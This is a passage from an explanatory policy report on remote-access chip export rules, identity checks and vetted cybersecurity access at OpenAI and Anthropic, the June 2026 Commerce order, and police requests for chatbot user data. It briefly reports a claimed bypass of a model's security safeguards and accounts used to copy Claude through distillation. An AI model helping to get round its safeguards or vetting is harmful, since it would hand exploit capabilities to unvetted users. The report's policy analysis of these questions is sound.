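By then the government was more worried about Chinese AI companies than about hackers with rented servers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could remotely use chips equivalent to 670,000 H100s. That would increase its supply of advanced computing power by about 60% in 2026, implying it had the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s of its own. At the speed in the example, 670,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four days. The 670,000 estimate rests on press reports about rental deals, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of this capacity Chinese customers use, or for what.

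Commerce had long believed that it could not regulate these rentals. It advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It could still warn companies, and its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule listed a new warning sign for cloud providers: a request to help train certain models for a company based outside a group of favored countries. These were models with private weights that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 Commerce published separate guidance with its own warning signs, such as a buyer with no record of acquiring advanced chips before the 2022 controls,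 or a data center without the power supply to run such chips. Companies can use this kind of guidance to decide when to ask more questions, but it does not create a file on every large customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over rentals. The House passed its version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate version was still in committee when IAPS assessed it later that year. The Senate bill covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, on which customers install their own software. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could avoid the law by training its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs that software, and recommends covering both. The House version seems to cover finished software as well, which could let Commerce control who uses an American AI model. Commerce had already restricted two of Anthropic's models in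 June 2026 under other powers, but IAPS thought it unclear whether those powers covered remote use.

In November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which regulates the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies with a Chinese parent count too. A data center that takes on such customers after it receives the chips needs a license at that point. Commerce exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

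The rule, which took effect on 19 November, sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed in the example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far below the level Egan and Heim had in mind. Splitting is also less useful under the rule, because each of the four providers in the example would have 2,500 chips, more than three times the limit. A Chinese customer would have to spread its 10,000 chips over at least 14 data centers, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centers linked closely enough to work as one count together.

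The rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. The data centers must learn where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but not which individuals use the computers. A Chinese company can try to hide its ownership of a customer behind a firm in a third country. On the supply side, Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The rule now requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this license requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs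 China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

An earlier rule relies even more on private companies. For certain chip exports to China to be licensed, the recipient must run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips (Federal Register, 2026). A company that may be in China is therefore responsible for turning away customers the American government distrusts.

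It is too early to know whether the November rule will work. Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, and the public can comment until 19 January. The announcement, BIS (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer legal authority over such rentals.

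### Small runs and finished models

A computing threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers also exempts some dangerous ones. Egan and Heim point out that some specialized models that took little computing power to train had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They chose not to lower the threshold to cover these models because providers would then collect too much information for anyone to use. Their scheme also starts with cloud companies, so it would not cover developers with their own chips unless the government extended it, which they suggest considering.

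The larger gap concerns people who use existing models, since Egan and Heim's scheme deals with training. Someone who ran a downloaded open-weight model on eight rented H100s, day and night for a year, would use about 10²³ operations at the speed in the example. That is a thousandth of the threshold, so the provider would have no reason to ask for more than a payment card. Someone who types the same requests into a commercial chatbot rents no chips at all. Anthropic accused laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the checks that could have stopped them were Anthropic's own.

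## Identity checks for access to AI models

An AI company can see more of what its customers do than a cloud provider can, because every prompt arrives on its own servers. For years OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless asked new users for little that proved who they were. Since April 2025 both have added identity checks, though only for certain users and certain abilities. By late 2026 they ran five main ones between them:

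| Check | What the user supplies | Who holds the documents, and for how long | What passing unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organization verification | A government ID and perhaps a selfie, company records, or both | Not stated on the help page | Some models and features for developers |
| OpenAI, age check | A selfie, a government ID, or both | Persona, for up to 7 days | ChatGPT without teen protections |
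| OpenAI, security access for individuals | A government ID, on a paid account with a hardware security key | Not stated on the help page | Fewer refusals of security work |
| Anthropic, consumer identity check | A government ID and perhaps a selfie | Persona, for a period Anthropic sets but does not state | Certain capabilities, or continued use of an account |
| Anthropic, security access | The same, plus company records and evidence of security work for organizations | As above for the ID | Fewer refusals of security work, and the Mythos models |

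### Developers and teenagers

OpenAI started its identity checks with developers, who send prompts to its models from their own software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that a developer had to show an ID from a country where OpenAI offers this service, and that each ID could verify only one organization. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers, including those in hostile countries, and to ensure that each developer used the models for only one organization.

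OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently sets separate checks for companies and people. A company gives its legal name, address and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person photographs an original ID and may verify only one account or organization, so someone who wants fifty verified accounts needs fifty people's documents. A developer who fails verification keeps their existing access, but OpenAI does not explain individual decisions and its staff cannot override them.

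The age check affects far more people. ChatGPT tries to predict whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as violent or sexual roleplay. An adult can lift the limits by sending a selfie or an ID to Persona, an identity verification company, which gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users may cover the number on their ID before photographing it.

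TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put adults in teen mode, and quoted users who would rather cancel than send a selfie. These complaints do not show how often the predictions are wrong. A misclassified adult can keep using the restricted version without identifying herself. If she verifies her age once through Persona, OpenAI stops predicting it from how she uses the service.

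### Anthropic's checks on ordinary accounts

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Under its July 2026 privacy policy, Anthropic may collect a picture of the ID, the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software can compare with another picture of the same face. The policy applies to consumer accounts but not business plans, according to Anthropic's summary of the changes.

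The policy gives only "certain circumstances" as the reason for a check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds that users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine "platform integrity checks". An Anthropic employee quoted by The Next Web said the policy was unrelated to the launch of its most capable models. A precise list of triggers would help people avoid them, much as the published $10,000 threshold helps people who split cash deposits, but without one, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic asks the right people.

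Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not keep copies. On its help page, Anthropic promises to disclose verification data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only in response to valid legal process. Its privacy policy is looser. According to a comparison of the old and new texts by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the policy lets Anthropic share personal data with authorities or others when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm or enforcing its terms. Users can't easily tell which rule would apply to their verification data.

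A user who passes the check can still lose the account. In June 2026, an Anthropic page listed reasons the company might ban someone after verification, including being under 18 or having created the account in an unsupported country. The November version no longer gives those two examples.

Legal penalties may discourage companies from demanding face scans of everyone. According to The Next Web, Illinois law allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation against companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law. Anthropic's policy describes verification as something users "choose" to do, though users who refuse presumably can't use whatever required the check.

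### Vetted access for security work

A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. Anthropic therefore released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards that block much security work. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a limited group, with access decided by an identity check.

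As of April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI opened its tools to more people and unlocked stronger ones at higher levels of verification. By the autumn both companies had access tiers and took applications.

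OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work, such as analyzing malware, and individuals can apply. The Red tier covers advanced testing of systems that the tester has permission to attack, and only organizations can apply. OpenAI says approval for Red does not automatically include access to the most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI requires individual members to be at least 18, pass an ID check and use a hardware security key, a small device that signs the user in with a secret nobody can copy off it. It gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one. A thief who steals a verified researcher's password can't use her access without the key. The key does less to stop a researcher from sharing her access, since she can lend the device or type in someone else's questions. OpenAI bans reselling access and submitting other people's requests, but it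 has to detect violations by other means.

OpenAI also reported that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed some people's access and asked them to apply again. It called this its own error but did not explain on its help page what went wrong or how many people were affected.

Anthropic expanded its own program on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

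| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 |

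For the middle tier, Anthropic asks for much more than proof of identity. A security firm can cite a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or a recognized accreditation. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. A borrowed passport would not be enough, and a false record that met these requirements would take years to build. The drawback is that capable people who work alone can't apply for anything above Defense Access.

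Anthropic can refuse access even after confirming an applicant's identity. It also considers whether someone might divert the capabilities or whether a government could compel access to them, so a security company could be refused because of the laws of the country it works in. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption from retention for Anthropic's top models can keep it. For everyone else, Anthropic has both the user's identity and the content of their work. A tester's prompts may describe security weaknesses that a client hasn't fixed, which would make these records valuable to a thief.

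The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, so it presumably learns who the applicants are before they get access. In the other schemes in this history, the authorities usually needed a warrant, a suspicion or a broken rule to get a name from a private custodian. Few US power companies are likely to mind being identified to the government, but a foreign one might. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier program for chosen organizations, move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models.

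### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person, in any country, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

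A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which would give users the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much more limited method, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. It also said that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic's account is more specific than the reported one, but its own product was at stake.

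Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The data it held on an ordinary user couldn't establish nationality. An IP address gives a rough location, but it doesn't distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one. Many identity documents don't help either, since a driving licence does not generally show citizenship.

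Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by a law firm for such customers, points out that requests also come from internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that calls a model on somebody's behalf. An American company's coding tool might send Anthropic a request from an employee in Toronto. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using its models through its customers' software, which an ID check on every account holder would not have revealed.

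On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone for Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

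On the same day another developer, apparently OpenAI with GPT-5.6 (Mayer Brown does not name it), began a staged release of models it had already shown to the government. At the government's request, it offered them first to a few trusted partners and told officials who those partners were. The company called this a short-term step. The arrangement was based on an executive order of 2 June that had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models.

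Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Access returned the next day. Lutnick's explanation on X was that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

### Is using a model an export?

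Commerce relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also used its power to tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that either power is broad enough. A person who sends Claude a prompt gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The advice that led Commerce not to control cloud rentals also puts remote use of cloud software outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. The pending Remote Access Security Act suggests that legislators think Commerce currently lacks power over remote access. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, whereas the June order covered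 every foreigner in the world.

The government's case is stronger than these objections suggest, but it is a case for controlling certain outputs going to certain countries. If a model writes working attack code on request, the answer itself is dangerous, whether or not the weights are ever transferred. Someone who receives such code has arguably gained more than they would from many of the technical documents that export law already covers. Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce may have been aiming only at these offensive outputs, and that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That concern does not explain why a Canadian office worker should need a license to use Fable 5 for ordinary work.

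Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal removed the main reason for a court to decide that question. Commerce's November rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips does not settle it either, because the rule licenses moving the chips rather than using them remotely.

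As long as the question stays open, AI companies have a reason to find out their users' nationalities. A company that knew them could have kept serving Americans in June. The government would also have found it much easier to order that company to cut off everyone else, since one objection to such an order is that nobody can carry it out without shutting down completely.

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

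In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the campaigns to copy Claude's abilities had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Spreading the work across so many accounts made each one look more like an ordinary customer.

An identity check with a limit of one account per person would make this more expensive. If each borrowed identity cost $100 (an illustrative figure), 24,000 of them would cost $2.4 million. That is a lot for a fraudster but little for a laboratory that can afford to train a leading model. The limit would help more by forcing the work into fewer accounts. A laboratory with only 1,000 identities would have to push 16,000 exchanges through each one, which would be much easier to notice.

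The figures are from before Anthropic introduced its ID checks in April, so they show the problem but not the effect of the checks. Neither company appears to have published how many fraudulent accounts it had before and after introducing checks, or how many people fail them. The best argument that the checks work is therefore still the reasoning about cost.

Resale is a simpler way around identity checks. A reseller opens accounts in its own name, or in names it has bought, and passes on prompts from customers who never identify themselves. The AI company has then verified someone other than the person using the model. Both companies forbid this in their security programs. Anthropic requires separate approval before a member uses its access to serve clients, and even then the clients may not prompt the model themselves. Businesses that build apps on a model also stand between the AI company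 and the end user, but legitimately. A company that wanted to know every end user would have to make these businesses run checks too.

### Leaked documents

Documents collected for identity checks can leak. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that intruders had got into a customer-service contractor's systems, and that images of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have been exposed. The contractor had the images because users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. A service that normally deletes documents quickly may still keep a separate set for appeals, because support staff need to see them.

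Persona itself then raised concerns. The files that researchers found on a government-authorized endpoint in February 2026 described facial recognition checks against watchlists (Gioino, 2026) and searches for politically exposed persons, a term banks use for officials and others who present a higher risk of corruption. In vmfunc's *the watchers, pt. 2*, one of the researchers counted 269 types of check in 53 megabytes of source code and pointed to code concerned with filing suspicious activity reports to FinCEN.

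According to an update to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona stated that the files came from a test system separate from its live ones, that no personal data was exposed, that no customer used all 269 checks and that it did not work for any federal agency. These statements don't strictly contradict what the researchers found, because an address can have government authorization before any agency uses it. The researchers had obtained software but no records of anyone's face or passport.

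They went further and warned that OpenAI might have built an internal watchlist covering all its users, according to Ars Technica's *Fury over Discord’s age checks explodes after shady Persona test in UK*. The evidence was weak, since a name in source code shows at most what a system was designed to hold. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Ars Technica, so users had little information to weigh against the suspicion. Discord stopped using Persona.

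Some of the distrust arose because Founders Fund, co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel is not on the board and has no role in the company's operations. Persona's investors matter less than how much data it may hold. It works for OpenAI, Anthropic and the games platform Roblox, among others, so one breach could expose people who thought they were dealing with unrelated companies. A deletion period limits the damage, but unfortunately only OpenAI's age check states one.

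### Open-weight models

Someone denied access by both OpenAI and Anthropic can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. The model's developer has no account to verify, cannot see the prompts, and cannot withdraw the model later. The person can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The checks therefore matter only while closed models can do things that open ones can't. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it predicted that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner". It wants defenders to repair their systems before then, which is a reasonable aim. Keeping criminals away from the best model for a year achieves little if defenders don't use the time, so vetted access could be judged by how many flaws the verified defenders fix before everybody has a comparable tool.

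### Checking everyone or only a few

People who want universal checks can point out that much of the harm so far has come through ordinary accounts. The man whom xAI sued allegedly needed only an image generator that millions of people use, and the laboratories that copied Claude used ordinary access to the model. Identity checks limited to a few dangerous abilities would have missed both. The bank records also show that names are most useful when collected before the crime. A company that waits until a user does something terrible may find only a stolen card and a stranger's phone number.

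One argument for checking only a few people is that determined offenders can evade universal checks, which intrude on everyone else's privacy. South Korea collected identities from everyone who commented on its largest sites, but determined offenders could use someone else's name. With AI, they could also switch to a downloaded model, while everyone else would have to attach a passport to an account in which they may have discussed an illness or a divorce. If a company checks only a few thousand security professionals, it can ask for evidence that is hard to fake, and the applicants have a professional reason to supply it.

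The June order exposed a weakness in limited checks, which assume that the company can keep dangerous abilities away from people it hasn't checked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only safeguards kept hundreds of millions of unverified users from using abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted ones. Anthropic acknowledges that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and it expects someone to find a general method eventually. To compensate, it monitors use, and since Fable 5 it has kept customers' data for 30 days to look for successful attacks. Avoiding identity checks for everyone therefore depends partly on monitoring everyone, though some users would rather show a passport once than have a company keep their prompts.

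I find the case for limited checks stronger, mainly because the people a universal check is meant to stop are the ones who would get around it. Limited checks do leave banned users free to open new accounts, but a company could recognize a returning user without asking everyone for a name.

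## How an AI company identifies a user to the authorities

An AI company can identify a user to the authorities in two ways. It can hand over the user's data when police or prosecutors demand it with a subpoena, court order or warrant, or it can notice an alarming conversation and go to the police itself, which is called a referral. Someone outside the company decides that there are grounds for a demand, while the company's own software and staff decide whether to make a referral, and no judge has to agree. The company doesn't need to have checked the user's passport in either case, because ordinary account data usually lead to an organization that knows the user's name.

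### What a subpoena, an order and a warrant yield

American companies answer these demands under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that requires stronger grounds for more revealing data.

| Document | What the police need | What an AI company hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's approval | Name, address, times of use, IP addresses, means of payment |
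| Court order | Specific facts that persuade a judge the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | The same details and other records about the account, but no prompts or answers |
| Warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must find | Prompts, answers and uploaded files as well |

The Act also permits, but does not require, a company to disclose data without any of these documents if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

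Congress passed the Act long before chatbots existed, and a prosecutor could argue that a prompt is not a communication because no person receives it. Pfefferkorn replies that for more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of that communication. On this reasoning, prompts and answers are contents too, and the police need a warrant for them. The agent who applied for the 2025 ChatGPT warrant cited the Act's provisions on contents, which suggests that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants.

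The protection therefore depends partly on whether companies insist on it. OpenAI requires a warrant before it discloses prompts, but xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves it unclear whether a subpoena is enough.

Police who don't yet have a warrant can ask a company to keep the data while they get one. OpenAI's policy is to preserve an account's data for 90 days after such a request, and the agency can extend this by another 90. Foreign police often need the American government's help under a legal assistance treaty, although OpenAI sometimes accepts their orders directly. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Irish police need an order authorized by a judge to get data from it.

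Victims and other private parties have a separate procedure. In April, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers and individuals who want to serve a civil subpoena. It promised to notify the user, where the law allows, before disclosing anything.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests every six months. The latest figures are from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 and Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025. The numbers in parentheses count the requests that led the company to disclose data. OpenAI's 2026 summary does not include these numbers.

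| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half, still fewer than one for every million weekly users. By comparison, agencies search the database of bank reports millions of times a year.

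OpenAI does not always give the police the data they request. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in 65% of requests for account details, 83% of requests for content, and only one of ten emergency requests. It did not explain why the other requests produced no data, but some may have been invalid and others may have concerned people with no account. These figures exclude national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of them in the same six months.

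Pfefferkorn expects the number of requests to keep rising because agencies learn from each other which companies hold useful data. Nobody publishes how many of these requests helped solve a crime.

### The warrant for a known prompt

The 2025 warrant that Forbes reported is the best-known request to OpenAI, but its importance is easy to overstate. Homeland Security Investigations had been looking since 2019 for the person running at least 15 dark-web forums, which had at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*. The suspect told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. He also pasted part of a Donald Trump-style poem about loving the song "Y.M.C.A."

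Neither text had anything to do with the crime, but the agents wanted them because OpenAI could search for the account that had produced them. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so a long answer works almost like a fingerprint, even if thousands of people have typed the same question. The two long answers in the warrant made it very unlikely that OpenAI would name an innocent user. A warrant with only a short, common prompt would lack this protection, although OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns.

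OpenAI complied, but the investigators did not need its data to find their suspect. He had told the agent that he was having medical examinations, had lived in Germany for seven years and had a father who served in Afghanistan. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, he also said he was too heavy for the military, and recruiters confirmed that an applicant fitting the description had since lost weight. Those clues pointed to a 36-year-old who had worked at an American air base in Germany.

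Gizmodo also reported that the government had not asked OpenAI for identifying information, but heise and Pfefferkorn both list names, addresses and payment data among the items in the warrant. Either way, investigators probably used OpenAI's records to confirm a suspicion and gather evidence, which is also how police mostly use bank records.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

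OpenAI's software flagged possible violence in a ChatGPT account linked to a mass shooter in British Columbia, and staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a brief to Canadian ministers, reports that the software flagged her conversations several times and that employees argued about a referral before the company's leaders decided against it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reported that staff had considered one. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

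The failure was more in the trigger for contacting the police than in identification. OpenAI probably held enough information in June 2025 for the police to find the shooter, but it banned her instead. The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI found the account, but the company presumably matched her name or other account details. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, which came more than seven months later.

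O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. She also wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would report it. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the threshold at which its software raises a flag.

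OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. O'Leary didn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence. Those accounts would have been a sensible place to start, because the software had flagged them and staff had judged them bad enough to ban.

### Why most flags are wrong

Looser criteria catch more dangerous people, but they also catch more people who are writing a crime novel or venting about a boss. ChatGPT's size makes this problem much worse. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose that 12,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are planning serious harm, and that the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

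It would correctly flag 0.9 × 12,000 = 10,800 people. It would also flag 0.001 × 1,199,988,000 people, or about 1.2 million, who are planning nothing. The share of flags that are right is therefore

10,800 ÷ (10,800 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching every planner would raise this share only to about 1%. Reducing the error rate among innocent users helps far more:

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
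|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200,000 | 10,800 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 10,800 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 12,000 | 10,800 | 47% |

Human reviewers remove many of the false alarms. At the highest error rate, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of one week's flags. If they dismissed 99% of the false alarms and upheld 90% of the correct flags, they would refer 12,000 innocent people and 9,720 real planners to the police, so more than half of the referrals would still be wrong.

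The real numbers could be better or worse. A company can combine signals, such as repeated flags over weeks, and a person flagged five times is more likely to be dangerous than someone flagged once. But a planner who says little to the chatbot gives the software little to find. OpenAI doesn't publish its error rates, and its transparency page has no count of the people it has reported to police over violence.

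Figures from Anthropic's Transparency Hub give a rough idea of how often an AI company makes wrong decisions about users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is about one in ten appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate is hard to work out, because many wrongly banned people never appeal and many fraudsters open another account instead of appealing. The figures also cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported country. A mistaken referral can do more harm than the loss of an account, because it can bring armed police to someone's home.

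### Forged emergencies and orders for everyone's chats

The emergency exception is the easiest to abuse, because the company has to decide quickly and no judge is involved. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who posed as police. The hackers had sent forged emergency requests in 2021 from hacked law enforcement email accounts. Some of the victims were then harassed or targeted in fraud attempts. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were still selling access to government email accounts for this purpose.

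An official sending OpenAI an emergency request must give a name and contact details, describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get a legal document, and say how the data would prevent harm. All requests go through a dedicated portal. These rules would stop a lazy impostor, but a hacker with a real officer's login could meet them. Calling the agency back on a number the company already has would be a better check. Companies could also notify the user after the emergency has passed, which would bring some forgeries to light. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's counts include forged requests, so it is unclear whether anyone has fooled either company this way.

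Courts can also require disclosures about users whom nobody suspects of anything. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for copying its articles, and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep all potentially relevant output. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that this included temporary chats and answers sent to paying developers, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but for months users could not be sure that chats they deleted would be erased.

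The newspapers then asked for the conversations themselves. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI objected that this would expose its users to the newspapers' lawyers and paid consultants. Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the court rejected the objection in January, finding that anonymization gave users enough protection and that the logs' relevance outweighed the risk.

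The court had some reason for its confidence, since a protective order limits what the newspapers may do with the logs and they have no interest in who the users are. But logs without account names still contain the details that people type about themselves, and Lermen and colleagues showed that a language model can identify people from such details. The main risk is a leak, or a later case in which the other side wants names.

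While fighting the demand, OpenAI announced plans to encrypt conversations on users' own devices so that it could not read them or give readable copies to a court or the police. However, OpenAI also wants automated systems to detect threats to life and other serious misuse, and to send those cases to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers would need some way to read flagged conversations despite the encryption. Whoever controlled the detection software could widen what it looks for, so the plan would face some of the same objections as key escrow.

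### Caught without an identity check

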